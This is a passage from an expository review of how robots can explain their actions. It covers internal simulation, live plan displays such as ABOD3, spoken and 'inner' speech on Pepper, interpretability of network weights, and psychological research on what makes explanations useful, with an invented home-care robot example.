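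### What the proposal leaves open

A robot can only re-run a simulation that it has stored. Winfield and Blackmore (2021), in *Experiments in Artificial Culture*, explain that the basic engine clears its memory at the end of every cycle, so its reasons for an action are lost half a second later. They think adding a long-term memory would be straightforward. If the robot remembered the what-if sequence that led to an action, it would in effect be recalling why it chose that action.

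Winfield and Blackmore add that the robot could also store the actions it tested but did not select, though they consider this less useful. That may be right for the robot stories they had in mind, but for a person who wants an explanation, the unselected actions are at least as important. If a user asks "Why didn't you stop?", the robot can answer only if it has kept its prediction for stopping, or the snapshot from which to simulate stopping again.

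The robot would not need to store much data. At about nine simulations every half second, the corridor robot would simulate some 65,000 actions in an hour, but a result such as "20 centimetres, dangerous" takes little storage. Finding the result that explains a particular action is harder. If the woman takes five seconds to ask about the turn, the engine will have run ten more cycles, and the robot's most recent action will probably be "carry on towards the armchair", not the turn. The robot might search back to the last time its choice of action changed, but that could still be the wrong moment if it made several small corrections.

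What-if questions raise a different problem, because someone or something has to translate them into terms the simulator can use. The corridor robot's simulator was two-dimensional. A simulator like that represents a person as a shape that moves across the floor, and might represent a person who has fallen as a longer shape that has stopped moving. If a user asked, "What would you do if I fell down?", the robot could simulate this scene and reply, "I would go round you."

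That prediction might be accurate, and the woman would be right to find it alarming. The robot could predict that it would call for help only if calling for help was on its list of candidate actions and its scoring gave that action a high value when somebody was on the floor. If nobody has programmed this, it is useful for her to find that out by asking.

People ask robots about more than movement. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), a dataset of users' questions for robots, has a category for what-if questions about challenges, errors and changed circumstances, such as "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" To answer that by simulation, a robot would need a model of grippers and cloth. Other questions need no simulation. For example, "Do you need to be charged?" is about the robot's internal state, so the robot can answer by reading its battery level.

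*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review, places questions about the future ("what if I do X?") and questions about a past that didn't happen ("what if I had acted differently?") on separate levels of causal reasoning. A consequence engine already answers questions about the future, because it computes what would follow from every candidate action. To answer a question about the past, the robot has to restore the earlier situation and change one thing while leaving everything else as it was. The review adds that the robot should understand which changes to the input would change the result. This gives a useful test of an explanation, as the following example shows.

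### An example with numbers

The home-care robot is carrying the glass of water towards the armchair when the woman gets up and walks across its path. The engine simulates three actions and predicts, for each, how close the robot would come to her and how long it would be delayed (all the numbers are invented):

| Action | Closest approach | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight ahead | 0.2 m | 0 s |
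| Turn left | 0.9 m | 3 s |
| Stop | 0.6 m | 5 s |

The robot's rule is to reject any action that would bring it within 0.5 metres of somebody, then take the remaining action with the shortest delay. Going straight ahead fails because it would bring the robot within 0.2 metres of somebody. Turning left and stopping both pass. The robot turns left because that would delay it by 3 seconds, while stopping would delay it by 5.

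When a user asks, "Why did you do that?", the robot can answer, "I turned left because I would have come within 20 centimetres of you if I had gone straight on." That distance changed the robot's decision, because going straight on has no delay and the robot would have done it if the distance had been acceptable.

The explanation "I turned left because that kept me 90 centimetres away from you" would also be true, but misleading. She might conclude that the robot always gives her as much room as it can, when under the rule, extra distance beyond half a metre makes no difference. If stopping had left 1.5 metres between them, the robot would still have turned left, because turning left was quicker.

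If she asks, "Why didn't you stop?", the correct answer is, "Stopping would have been safe too, but it would have delayed me by five seconds instead of three." The robot turned instead of stopping only to save time. Saying that it might have bumped into her would sound more natural, but it would be false, because the engine predicted a distance of 0.6 metres and the rule accepted it. She may not like the correct answer, particularly if she would rather the robot stood still when she walks past, but she needs to hear it if she is to ask someone to change the rule.

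**"What would you do if there were a chair on your left?"** The robot adds a chair to the simulated scene and tests the three actions again. Suppose the rule protects furniture as well as people, and turning left would now take the robot within 0.3 metres of the chair. The rule then allows neither going straight ahead nor turning left, so the robot can only stop. It answers, "I would stop and wait for you to pass. That would delay me by about five seconds."

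If the chair is there and the woman is walking so close to the robot that even stopping would leave only 0.4 metres between them, the rule rejects all three actions. That leaves the robot with no action to take, so the designer needs to add something to handle this case.

The scoring formula from the corridor experiment does produce an action in this case. Let the base value be minus the delay, and let the penalty for danger be 500 points:

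| Action | Score when she first crosses | Score when nothing is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight ahead | 0 − 500 = −500 | 0 − 500 = −500 |
| Turn left | −3 | −3 − 500 = −503 |
| Stop | −5 | −5 − 500 = −505 |

When she first crosses, turning left has the highest score, just as under the rule. But when nothing is safe, every action gets the same penalty, so the engine picks the one with the shortest delay. That action is going straight ahead, the worst of the three because it brings the robot closest to her. A separate reflex like the one in the corridor robots might still prevent a collision.

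The rule and the formula agree whenever at least one action is safe, so the woman could live with the robot for months without learning which one it uses. She could find out by asking, "What would you do if you had no room to avoid me?" An engineer could ask the same question before the robot entered her home. This is a good argument for what-if answers, provided the robot computes them with the same scoring it uses when it moves.

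### What engineers have built since 2018

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues describe what is probably the most complete system to combine an internal simulation with a record of reasons, which they built and tested on real robots. An ethical layer added above the robot's normal control system simulates the consequences of possible behaviours, then applies explicit logical rules to the results to choose between them. The team used Asimov's laws of robotics as the rules for the demonstration because they are simple and well known, not because it thought them adequate.

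Bremner and colleagues argue that a person must be able to follow how the robot got from its data to a decision, so a record of sensor data and control processes is not enough. They therefore wrote the rules in a belief-desire-intention language and added an "ethical black box" that logs how the layer operates. In the living-room example, this log could contain the three predicted distances and the step that rejected going straight ahead. Because the rules are explicit, the team could also use formal verification, which mathematically checks every decision the rules allow, to confirm that the robot's choices follow its code of ethics.

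The log is for people who examine a decision afterwards. Bremner and colleagues mention that their approach could allow explanations that people can understand, but the woman in the living room would still need somebody to read the log for her.

Scientific American reported in 2018 that Winfield next planned to give his robots the ability to describe their intended or past actions in words. He thought a good test would be whether one robot could hear another say, for example, "I'm going to hold the elevator door" and simulate that action correctly. Two years later, *Why Did You Just Do That?*, the abstract of a talk Winfield gave at a conference, described self-explaining social robots as current work in a project called RoboTIPS. The project does not appear to have published a test of such a robot. In 2021, Winfield and Blackmore wrote that they had "theorised" that the engine could be used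 for storytelling between robots, and they still discussed the experiments as possibilities.

*Introducing RISK* (2022) proposed a similar idea for systems based on deep learning. RISK, short for Rapid Internal Simulation of Knowledge, is meant to simulate what it knows in real time so that it can examine hypothetical situations before it decides. People without technical training could watch these simulations to see the reasoning behind an action. The two-page abstract describes first steps with a can on a table in the Gazebo robot simulator. It leaves work with a real robot, spoken explanations and a user study for future work, and no later study of RISK seems to have appeared.

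Eight years after Winfield's proposal, nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people question a robot with a consequence engine and the robot answers by re-running its simulation. A robot could plausibly be built to give the "why" and "what if" answers he proposed, but there is no evidence yet on how well they work or whether people find them helpful.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tests part of this idea in a two-dimensional game, using a world model, which is a learned model that predicts how an agent's surroundings will change. People watched videos of an agent failing to make coffee and had to work out what someone had tampered with. The recipes included ingredients such as lava, so that people could not rely on common sense about coffee to find the answer. The explanation showed the state that the agent would have expected before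 taking a different action. Similarly, the home-care robot might show the woman the living room with a clear path ahead, the situation in which it would have gone straight on.

That study measures whether an explanation helps people find the cause of a failure, which is a better test than asking whether they liked it. But its agent operates in a small grid, so the study can't show how well the method would work in a real room.

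The simulations themselves have also become more sophisticated. The engine in the corridor ran each action once per cycle and got one predicted path. *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) instead runs many simulations of the same choice, each with slightly different physical conditions, and averages the results. If a run k has the consequence c(k), such as the severity of an impact, the expected consequence over K runs is

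(c(1) + c(2) + … + c(K)) / K.

This is more realistic than a single run, because a robot never has exact information about how heavy or slippery things are, but it makes the explanation harder to phrase. If the home-care robot simulates its left turn ten times, it might stay 0.95 metres from the woman in nine runs and come within 0.45 metres in the other. The average is 0.9 metres, as before, so the turn still passes a rule based only on the average. But the explanation "I would have stayed 90 centimetres away from you" would leave out a one-in-ten chance of coming closer than the rule allows. A better answer would be, "I expected to keep well clear of you, but there was a small chance that I would come too close."

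## What does a user learn from the robot's internal states and parameters?

Few robots have an internal simulation, but every robot that acts on its own has parameters and a changing state. Its makers could disclose these by publishing its code or weights, keeping a log, showing its current state on a screen, or having the robot describe that state aloud. These methods help different people answer different questions. A user waiting for the robot to bring a glass of water could probably use only the screen and the spoken description.

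### Published code and logs

A programmer can learn from published code how a robot makes decisions in general. Wortham (2016), for example, published the source code of Instinct, a planner for small, cheap robots. Anyone who reads C++ can use it to work out how the planner chooses between a robot's goals.

The code doesn't specify a particular robot's goals. *Instinct* (Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson, 2019) describes a robot that keeps its goals in a separate plan, stored in memory alongside its settings. A later version of the code also lets a program change a goal's priority while the robot is running, so a published plan may not match the one a user's robot is following. A programmer with the code, the plan and the current priorities could work out what the robot does when its battery is low and somebody is in the way, but couldn't tell from them why it turned this morning.

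An engineer or accident investigator needs a log to establish what happened, in what order, and what triggered it. The "ethical black box" that Bremner and colleagues built is such a log for a robot's ethical layer. But a log records mistaken sensor readings, like the one the sunlight caused, in the same way as correct ones.

A detailed log also records the user's life. It could show when the woman gets up, when she takes her tablets and who visits her. In *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017) warn that hackers may target such data and that companies or governments may use it to profile people. They want developers to secure the data and tell users clearly what the robot collects and why.

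### How the Instinct planner chooses an action

At the University of Bath, Andreas Theodorou, Robert Wortham and Joanna Bryson studied how to show people a robot's state while it runs. Their robot used the Instinct planner, whose decisions are simple enough to display.

Instinct calls a robot's possible goals drives. Each drive has a priority and a releaser, which is a set of conditions that must hold before the drive can run. Several times a second, the planner checks the releasers and applies one rule:

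active drive = the released drive with the highest priority.

Suppose the home-care robot has two drives, "avoid obstacle" with priority 3 and "bring water" with priority 1 (the numbers are invented). While the path is clear, only "bring water" is released. When a sensor reads less than 40 centimetres, "avoid obstacle" is also released and takes control because its priority is higher. When the path clears, the robot goes back to bringing the water.

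Priorities can also change as the robot runs. In an example from Wortham and colleagues, the drive to recharge the battery might have medium priority when the battery is at 50%. If more important drives keep the robot busy until the battery falls to 10%, recharging gets the highest priority. A user who knew only the original order of priorities would be puzzled when the robot abandoned an important task to recharge.

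The robot in the Bath experiments, called R5, is a small vehicle on tracks. It searches a space for people, as a robot might after a building collapse. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, list its six drives, with the highest priority at the top:

| Drive | What releases it | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | An obstacle close by; the drive's priority starts low and rises with time | Shuts down for a fixed period to save its battery |
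| Protect Motors | A high motor current, for instance because the robot is stuck | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | Movement without scanning | Scans ahead for obstacles |
| Detect Human | Heat that could come from a person, an obstacle ahead, and enough distance travelled since the last confirmed detection | Moves and flashes coloured lights to get the person to move around in front of it |
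| Emergency Avoid | An obstacle very close to one of its corners | Reverses, then turns towards the clearer side |
| Roam | Being awake | Drives around and steers past obstacles |

Some of this would be hard to guess by watching the robot. For example, R5 sleeps only beside an obstacle, because people could trip over it if it shut down in the middle of the floor.

### The live trace and the ABOD3 display

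As Instinct runs, it reports each part of the plan it executes and whether that part succeeded, failed, hit an error or is still in progress. It also reports what it checks with the sensors. R5 sends these reports over wifi to a computer, which stores them with the time in milliseconds. Engineers can therefore watch the data live and read it later as a log.

A program called ABOD3 displays the robot's plan as a branching diagram. Each element flashes when the planner calls it, glows more strongly if the planner calls it often, and fades when the calls stop. Theodorou and colleagues point out that a planner like this may make thousands of calls a minute, so ABOD3 lets people hide the lower branches. They expect developers to want the detail and most other users to want an overview. They also cite Tullio and colleagues, who found that people without technical training could follow some basic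 ideas of machine learning but neither understood nor remembered information from inputs such as sensors.

There is good reason to think the trace is faithful, because the planner produces it while choosing the action. But the designers chose the labels. For example, "Detect Human" lights up when a sensor picks up suitable heat near an obstacle. Wortham and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a very accurate way to detect people, and an animal could also trigger it. A user who reads the label may think that R5 can recognise a human.

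A display might still prevent a good deal of confusion. *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016) describes a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds in an American community hospital, where nursing staff kept trying to work out why the robots behaved as they did. The staff wondered whether they had done something wrong, and sometimes mistook correct behaviour for an error. A screen showing "waiting for the lift" could have answered some of their questions.

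### Did the display help people understand R5?

Wortham and colleagues tested the display in two experiments with observers who had no training on the robot. In the first, 45 people watched a roughly five-minute video of R5 moving around a pen and interacting with a researcher. One group saw only the robot, while the other also saw ABOD3, which showed the top level of the plan and highlighted the drives as they ran. The team matched the groups as closely as it could, especially on gender and the number of programmers.

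The second experiment took place over three days at a science centre in Bristol, where 55 adults watched the real robot for at least three minutes. A large monitor in front of the pen showed the live display during some periods and was switched off during others.

Afterwards, the participants described in their own words what the robot was trying to do, why its lights flashed and what the person in the pen was doing. A researcher who didn't know which group each answer came from compared the answers with R5's actual drives and behaviour, and scored each one 0 for inaccurate, 1 for partly accurate or 2 for accurate.

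| Measure | Video, robot only | Video, with display | Science centre, robot only | Science centre, with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Accuracy of answers (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rating of its intelligence (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

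In both experiments, the display nearly doubled the accuracy of people's answers, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0065 for the video and p = 0.0013 at the science centre). This is better evidence than a questionnaire about how transparent the robot seems, because the researchers marked the answers against what R5 was programmed to do.

The table also shows that people's own reports of understanding are a poor guide to how much they understand. Of those who saw only the robot on video, 68% said they understood its objective, yet that group earned less than a third of the available points. People who saw the display were hardly more likely to say they understood, although their answers were much better.

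Many people were badly wrong about what the robot was doing even with the display in front of them. *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016), the first report on the video experiment, quotes participants with science or engineering degrees who had watched the video. One wondered whether R5 was making a 3D map and might then throw something into a bucket. Another thought it was aiming for a black spot in a picture. They seem to have guessed the robot's purpose from the objects in the pen.

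The display also highlighted "Sleep" whenever R5 stood still with its lights off, but only one person who saw it on video gave that as the reason for the stops. The question about the stops was ambiguous because R5 also stops briefly to scan, so Wortham and colleagues left it out of the score. They reworded it for the science centre, where six people answered correctly, and included it in the score. That should have raised the maximum score to eight, but they still give the range as 0 to 6. This doesn't affect the comparison between the groups, but it could make the absolute scores at the science centre look better than they were.

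Wortham's doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, reports that accuracy never rose above 59% in his experiments, which included larger online samples. He also covered the robot with a simple bee-like shell. People understood the robot better with the shell, perhaps because they watched it more closely, but the shell drew their attention away from the display and made the display less useful. A friendly-looking home-care robot might have the same problem.

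At the science centre, the display was on or off depending on the time of the visit, so the groups were not randomised, and their average ages were 48 and 40. Neither experiment had a group that saw the names of the drives without the live highlighting. A name like "Detect Human" is a large hint about what the robot is for, so a printed list of drives might have produced part of the improvement.

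The questions were also mostly about what the robot does in general. A display of drives would show the woman in the armchair that "avoid obstacle" interrupted "bring water", which would partly answer her question about the turn. She still wouldn't know what the obstacle was or whether there really was one.

In their paper on trust and utility, Wortham and colleagues suggest that people may feel less companionship from a machine once they can see how it works, so a display could be a drawback in a robot meant to keep somebody company. They add that a television provides some company even though nobody thinks it is alive. At the science centre, more people reported feeling happy (12 against 5) and excited (10 against 5) with the display than without it. The overall difference in reported emotion fell just short of statistical significance, but it does not support the concern about displays.

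### Speaking the running state aloud

Many robots have no screen, and users can't always see one from where they are sitting. Wortham and Rogers (2017), in *The Muttering Robot*, therefore tested a robot that spoke its choice of behaviour aloud as its plan ran. In these initial experiments, speech improved observers' understanding about as much as the visual display had, but had no significant effect on their emotional response.

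Speech can carry much less than a screen, though. Nobody can listen to thousands of plan steps a minute, so a program has to select a few. The home-care robot might say "avoiding obstacle" and then "bringing water". The woman would learn what the robot was doing and roughly why, without needing to understand a diagram. But she couldn't go back over what it had said, and a robot that talked all day would soon become annoying.

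In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction*, Nair, Rossi and Rossi studied how much a robot should say and when. They recruited 85 people, some of whom they later excluded, and used simple scenes in which a robot folded clothes or picked them up and put them down, sometimes with errors or unexpected behaviour. Short explanations in real time got the highest transparency score, followed by detailed explanations given when the robot changed its plan. The score measures how legible and predictable the robot's behaviour is, not whether the explanations are true.

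A talking robot can also make people too confident that they understand it. In his thesis, Wortham found that people who watched the robot on video reported much more confidence in their understanding when it spoke. He suggests that talking robots might deceive us more easily than silent ones. Other robots say much more than R5 did, but R5's plan was made of nameable goals, so its spoken labels at least corresponded to something in the controller.

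### Pepper's inner speech

Arianna Pipitone, Antonio Chella and colleagues at the University of Palermo have given robots what they call inner speech. In people, this is the silent talk we use to guide ourselves through a task. People can learn from a robot's inner speech only if they can hear it, so the robot speaks it aloud.

In the full design, the robot turns an event into words, looks up related concepts in its memory, and speaks them. It then treats its own speech as new input and repeats the process until no new concepts come up.

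Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues tested the idea with Pepper, a humanoid robot, in *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* (2023). Participants set a virtual table on a tablet, either by moving the cutlery themselves or by asking Pepper to do it. When Pepper talked to itself, its voice changed, its lights turned rainbow-coloured and it stopped gesturing, so that people could tell its self-talk from what it said to them.

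If a participant called Bill asks for the knife on the wrong side of the plate, Pepper first says to itself that Bill may not know the rule or may be testing it. It then asks him whether he really wants to break the rule. If Bill says yes, Pepper tells itself that it doesn't want to disappoint him, and puts the knife where he asked.

The researchers had written the robot's lines in advance so that every participant would hear the same ones, although what it says here sounds like a disclosure of its reasons. They replaced the loop's network of concepts with a list that matched each event to a sentence and each sentence to the next. Nothing in the design they describe calculates whether Bill would be disappointed. A more accurate explanation would be "You confirmed your request, so I am putting the knife on the left."

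The trial compared 33 people who heard the inner speech with 18 who heard only what Pepper said to them. They filled in questionnaires before and after, with these average results:

| Rating | With inner speech, before → after | Without inner speech, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (0 to 100) | 65.6 → 74.5 | 67.8 → 76.4 |
| How alive the robot seems (1 to 5) | 3.20 → 3.76 | 3.46 → 3.51 |
| How intelligent it seems (1 to 5) | 3.89 → 4.18 | 4.16 → 4.02 |

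Trust rose by almost the same amount in both groups, so meeting Pepper was apparently enough to raise it. None of the participants had seen a robot in person before. Inner speech made a significant difference to how alive and intelligent Pepper seemed, but not to ratings of its human-likeness, likeability or safety. Even the significant results are rather weak, because the p-values were 0.02 and 0.04 with six ratings tested, and many people had dropped out of the control group, leaving it small.

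Pipitone and colleagues suggest that hearing the robot's thoughts may have made its behaviour easier to understand, but none of their questionnaires tested this. They could, for example, have asked people to predict what Pepper would do with a misplaced glass, then compared the predictions with what it did. Without such a test, higher ratings are weak evidence of transparency. If scripted remarks make a machine seem more alive, they may even work against the principle that its machine nature should be transparent.

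A newer study, *The robot and the nurse prepare for surgery* (Pipitone, Cataldo and colleagues, 2026), used the loop itself instead of a fixed script. In it, Pepper taught people to arrange instruments on a virtual operating table. When the learner touches the suture scissors, the robot looks them up in a formal database of surgical knowledge. It finds that surgeons use them in the middle of the operation to cut sutures, and that they belong in the second row at the fourth point. It then puts this into a sentence. The word "suture" leads to a remark about stitches, which leads to another about sewing wounds.

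The pilot had two participants, a vascular surgeon and a person with no medical background. Each took one lesson with inner speech and one without. Pipitone and colleagues report that the inner speech helped them understand the instructions, reassured them and made them feel they had learned better. They acknowledge that two participants are too few to establish any of these effects.

The robot's speech in this study comes from what it retrieves, so it is closer to disclosure than the script was. But the robot mostly discloses knowledge about scissors. This is useful to a trainee nurse, but somebody who wants to know why the robot moved would need information about the robot itself.

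### Neural-network weights

R5's designers could show its plan because they had written it in terms that have names. A neural network learns its parameters, and they mean very little when read one at a time. A tiny piece of a network shows why. It takes a signal x, multiplies it by a weight w, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and multiplies by a second weight v:

output = v × max(0, w × x).

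A simple network might multiply a signal by one weight, w, and then by another, v. With w = 2 and v = 3, a signal of 1 gives an output of 6. With w = 6 and v = 1, the output is also 6, and the two versions agree for every other signal too. So a weight of 2 can't be read on its own, as a setting of "40 centimetres" can, because its effect depends on the other weights, of which a vision-language-action model may have billions.

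Published weights are still useful to experts, who can run the network on many scenes and see what it does. They can learn, for example, how the robot responds when somebody crosses its path, but only in the scenes they try.

Interpretability methods try to make a network more readable. They usually analyse its activations, the numbers it computes as it handles a particular scene, which are part of the robot's state. A common method is to train a probe, a small, simple model that predicts something about the scene from the activations. To train one to detect people, researchers would collect activations from thousands of scenes and label each scene by whether a person was ahead. If the probe also works on new scenes, the activations contain information about whether a person is there. A display could then show the words "person ahead" when the probe detects one.

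But the network may contain this information without using it to steer. To find out, researchers can shift the activations along the direction the probe found, to mimic a person being there, and watch the output. If the robot now turns in an empty room, the information affects its steering. If nothing changes, the label "person ahead" would be true but wouldn't explain why the robot turned.

Other methods don't need a list of concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then look at the scenes that activate a feature most strongly and try to name it. The name is their interpretation and can be wrong in the same way as "Detect Human".

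Researchers have begun to apply methods of this kind to vision-language-action models. At best, these methods identify some of the concepts a model represents and give evidence on whether those concepts influence its movements, which is far less than a complete plan like R5's. An expert also has to do the work separately for each model, and a probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Without a probe for "bright patch on the floor", the display would show nothing about the sunlight.

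### Disclosure and internal simulation compared

In the earlier example, the woman walks across the robot's path. A robot that disclosed its parameters and state would show her its half-metre rule, the fact that it had detected a person, and the action "turn left". A robot with an internal simulation could tell her how close it would have come to her if it had gone straight on.

The prediction is easier to understand and concerns the moment she asked about, but the rule covers every situation. An engineer who read the scoring formula could see that it is flawed for cases where no action is safe. A simulation would reveal that flaw only if somebody asked the right what-if question. A robot with a consequence engine could offer both the prediction and the rule.

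| | Disclosure of states and parameters | Internal simulation |
|---|---|---|
| What it shows | The half-metre limit, the preference for short delays, "person ahead" and "turn left" | The predicted result of each action, such as coming within 20 centimetres of her by going straight on |
| Who understands it | Engineers can use all of it; untrained people can use a simple display or spoken labels, though many still misunderstand | Probably most people, if the robot puts the result into plain words, but nobody appears to have tested this with users |
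| Does it answer what-if questions? | Only for someone who can apply the rule to the new situation | Yes, if the simulator can represent the situation |
| What it can leave out | What the other actions would have led to, and whether the sensors were right | Why the robot preferred one safe action to another, any reflex outside the simulation, and how uncertain the prediction was |
| How to check it | Compare the display with the sensor data, or change the limit and see whether the robot behaves differently | Compare the answer with the stored predictions, or recreate the scene and see what the robot does |

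## What must an explanation contain for a user to understand the robot?

A home-care robot with a consequence engine and readable parameters could tell the woman dozens of facts about a single turn, including the predicted distance for every action it tested, its half-metre limit, its battery level and the state of the floor. She probably wants only a sentence or two, so somebody has to decide which facts to include.

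In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications, by philosophers and psychologists, on how people explain things to one another. He found that people's explanations are contrastive (they say why one thing happened rather than another), selected (they mention only one or two causes) and social (they depend on what the listener already knows). He complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about good explanations, although the people who build a system are badly placed to judge what a layperson will find useful.

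### Why this rather than that?

When people ask why something happened, they usually expected something else. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. Suppose somebody asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain turning it on just as well.

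Similarly, the half-metre limit explains why the home-care robot turned left instead of going straight when the woman crossed its path, but not why it turned instead of stopping.

A foil doesn't have to be another action. Miller describes a classification by Van Bouwel and Weber that also includes contrasts between two objects and between two times. If the robot turns aside because of the patch of sunlight, the woman might have any of these questions in mind:

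- Why did you turn rather than go straight on? The robot's sensor gave a reading of 35 centimetres.
- Why did you turn when the vacuum cleaner went straight on? The vacuum cleaner turns only when its bumper touches something.
- Why did you turn today when you went straight on yesterday? Yesterday the curtains were closed.

The last answer would help her most because she could close the curtains again, but the robot could give it only if it had some record of the light.

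The user asks, "Why did you just do that?", without naming a foil, the alternative she has in mind. Lipton argued that reading such a question as "why that rather than not that?" doesn't help, because a full answer would have to list every cause. Miller suggests that a machine could use the normal course of events as the foil, or infer the foil from the person's gaze and gestures. The robot could also ask, "Did you expect me to stop?"

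### Which causes people mention

Even a simple event has far too many causes to list. Miller describes a causal chain that the psychologist Denis Hilton drew for a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident. The chain contains more than 20 events and 30 causes. People explaining such an accident mention very few of them.

When people explain an event, they tend to cite whatever was abnormal. The space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded without oxygen in the atmosphere, but "faulty seals" is a better explanation, because there is oxygen at every launch and most shuttles don't have faulty seals. By the same reasoning, the robot shouldn't tell the woman that it turned because its wheels were working. People also prefer to cite deliberate actions over accidents and natural events.

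These preferences can mislead them. In one of the experiments that Miller reviews, Tania Lombrozo described a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several separate ones. Many participants chose the single disease even when she gave them figures showing that the combination was more likely. They chose the combination only when it was much more likely.

Miller concludes from such findings that if the aim is to make people trust a system, simplicity and fit with what they already believe could matter as much as likelihood, or more. He adds that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if we want the listener to act in some positive way. Robot designers should be wary of this conclusion, because it gives up faithfulness for plausibility and would favour an answer like "I went round your walking frame". It makes more sense to use people's preferences only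 to choose among the true causes.

### Reasons and mere causes

People also explain deliberate and accidental behaviour differently. We ask for somebody's reasons for choosing a book, but for the cause of their fall. The psychologist Bertram Malle, whose theory Miller considers the most complete account of how people explain behaviour, built it on this distinction. For unintentional behaviour, he argues, people give only causes. For intentional behaviour they have three kinds of explanation:

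- A reason refers to what the person believed, wanted or valued. "I turned left to avoid bumping into you" has this form.
- A causal history explains where the reasons came from, for example in somebody's character or upbringing. Miller argues that a planner's built-in preference for low costs belongs here, because it works like a personality trait. The home-care robot's version would be "I always take the quickest safe option."
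- An enabling factor explains how the action could succeed, as in "There was enough room on the left."

Maartje de Graaf and Malle proposed that robots should explain their deliberate actions as people do, by citing beliefs and desires. People readily see beliefs and desires in things that have neither. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched a film of two triangles and a circle moving around described the shapes as having intentions and emotions. The argument is that if people interpret a robot in these terms anyway, the robot should use them to explain itself. Thellman and de Graaf restate this case in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* and contrast this language with decision trees, which are useful mainly to engineers. They add that the robot must be able to tell its deliberate actions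 from accidents. If its wheel slips on a wet floor, the robot should say so, because "I wanted to go left" would be false.

One objection is that this language misdescribes the machine, because a sensor reading of 35 centimetres is a number, and calling it a belief suggests that the machine has a mind. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (Kopecka and Such, 2025) discusses an argument that even perception requires more than reacting to the environment. For example, a sea anemone responds to light by changing its muscle tone, but that doesn't show that it perceives anything.

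Defenders can reply that talk of beliefs and desires is a simplification for people too. Miller notes that beliefs and desires may not truly cause human behaviour, but people use these concepts to model and predict one another. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, mentions a reading of the philosopher Daniel Dennett on which the same holds for robots. On that reading, someone can say that the robot "wants" to reach the armchair in order to predict what it will do, without believing that the desire exists.

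That reply works only to the extent that the predictions are right. Suppose the robot says, "I thought there was something on the floor." If a person said this, we could tell them the floor was clear and they would usually walk on. The woman might therefore tell the robot that nothing is there and expect it to go straight next time. If the controller can't use what she says, the word "thought" has misled her, and "my sensor detected something" would have been better. A robot can more safely say "I want to bring you the water" if its planner has stored that goal and will try another route when the first is blocked. Pepper had no such goal or planning behind its scripted line about not wanting to disappoint its user.

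### What people expect a robot to say

Kopecka and Such asked what explanations people expect from a household robot. In an online survey, they showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots. A third saw Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has an arm and a gripper but hardly looks human. A third saw Nao, a small humanoid, and the rest saw Nadine, which looks like a woman. Each participant read about ten household actions and wrote the explanation they would expect for each.

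This produced 1,800 explanations, which the researchers sorted into categories. They counted five of the categories as attributing a mental capacity to the robot:

| What the explanation refers to | Example, partly reworded | Mental capacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | The robot knows what temperature the user likes | Yes |
| Desire | To keep the plant healthy | Yes |
| Perception | The fridge was empty | Yes |
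| Feeling | The robot was fed up of being inside | Yes |
| Choice | I hung the washing up instead of using the dryer, to save money | Yes |
| Instruction | The user asked for recommendations | No |
| Regularity | It was a regular meal time | No |
| Technology | It was dark and the sensors were triggered | No |

Mental explanations made up 64% of explanations for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The correlation with human-like appearance was statistically significant but weak (0.18), and Kopecka and Such did not correct for the many tests they ran. Feelings appeared in only four explanations.

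The high percentages depend a good deal on the coding. "The fridge was empty" counts as mental because the robot must have perceived the fridge, but somebody could write that sentence without thinking about the robot's mind. Datteri points out that few studies of people and robots are designed to test whether people believe that robots really have minds. The results are better evidence of what people expect an explanation to contain, which is mostly facts about the surroundings, the purpose of an action and what the robot knows.

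Only two of the 1,800 explanations explicitly mentioned an alternative action. The survey gave people little reason to mention one, because the actions were ordinary chores and nothing surprising had happened. People also often leave the contrast unspoken, so the result is only weak evidence against Miller's claim that explanations are contrastive. Kopecka and Such cite research on autonomous vehicles in which explanations that mentioned the alternative gave people a better understanding. They acknowledge that their survey shows what people expect to hear, which may differ from what people would prefer or find useful.

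People may also credit a robot with abilities it doesn't have. In an online experiment by Thellman and de Graaf, 155 people watched a video of somebody trying to trick Pepper by moving a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one while the robot was looking the other way. 19% of participants explained what Pepper did next by attributing to it a belief about being deceived. This is a second-order belief, a belief about what is going on in somebody else's mind, and Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots mostly have no working equivalent.

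Participants who made this mistake were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation over resources. Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?*, say that researchers have paid little attention to beliefs of this kind. These beliefs could matter a great deal in a home. For example, a woman who assumes that her robot knows she hasn't heard its warning will expect it to repeat the warning.

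### The smallest difference between two models

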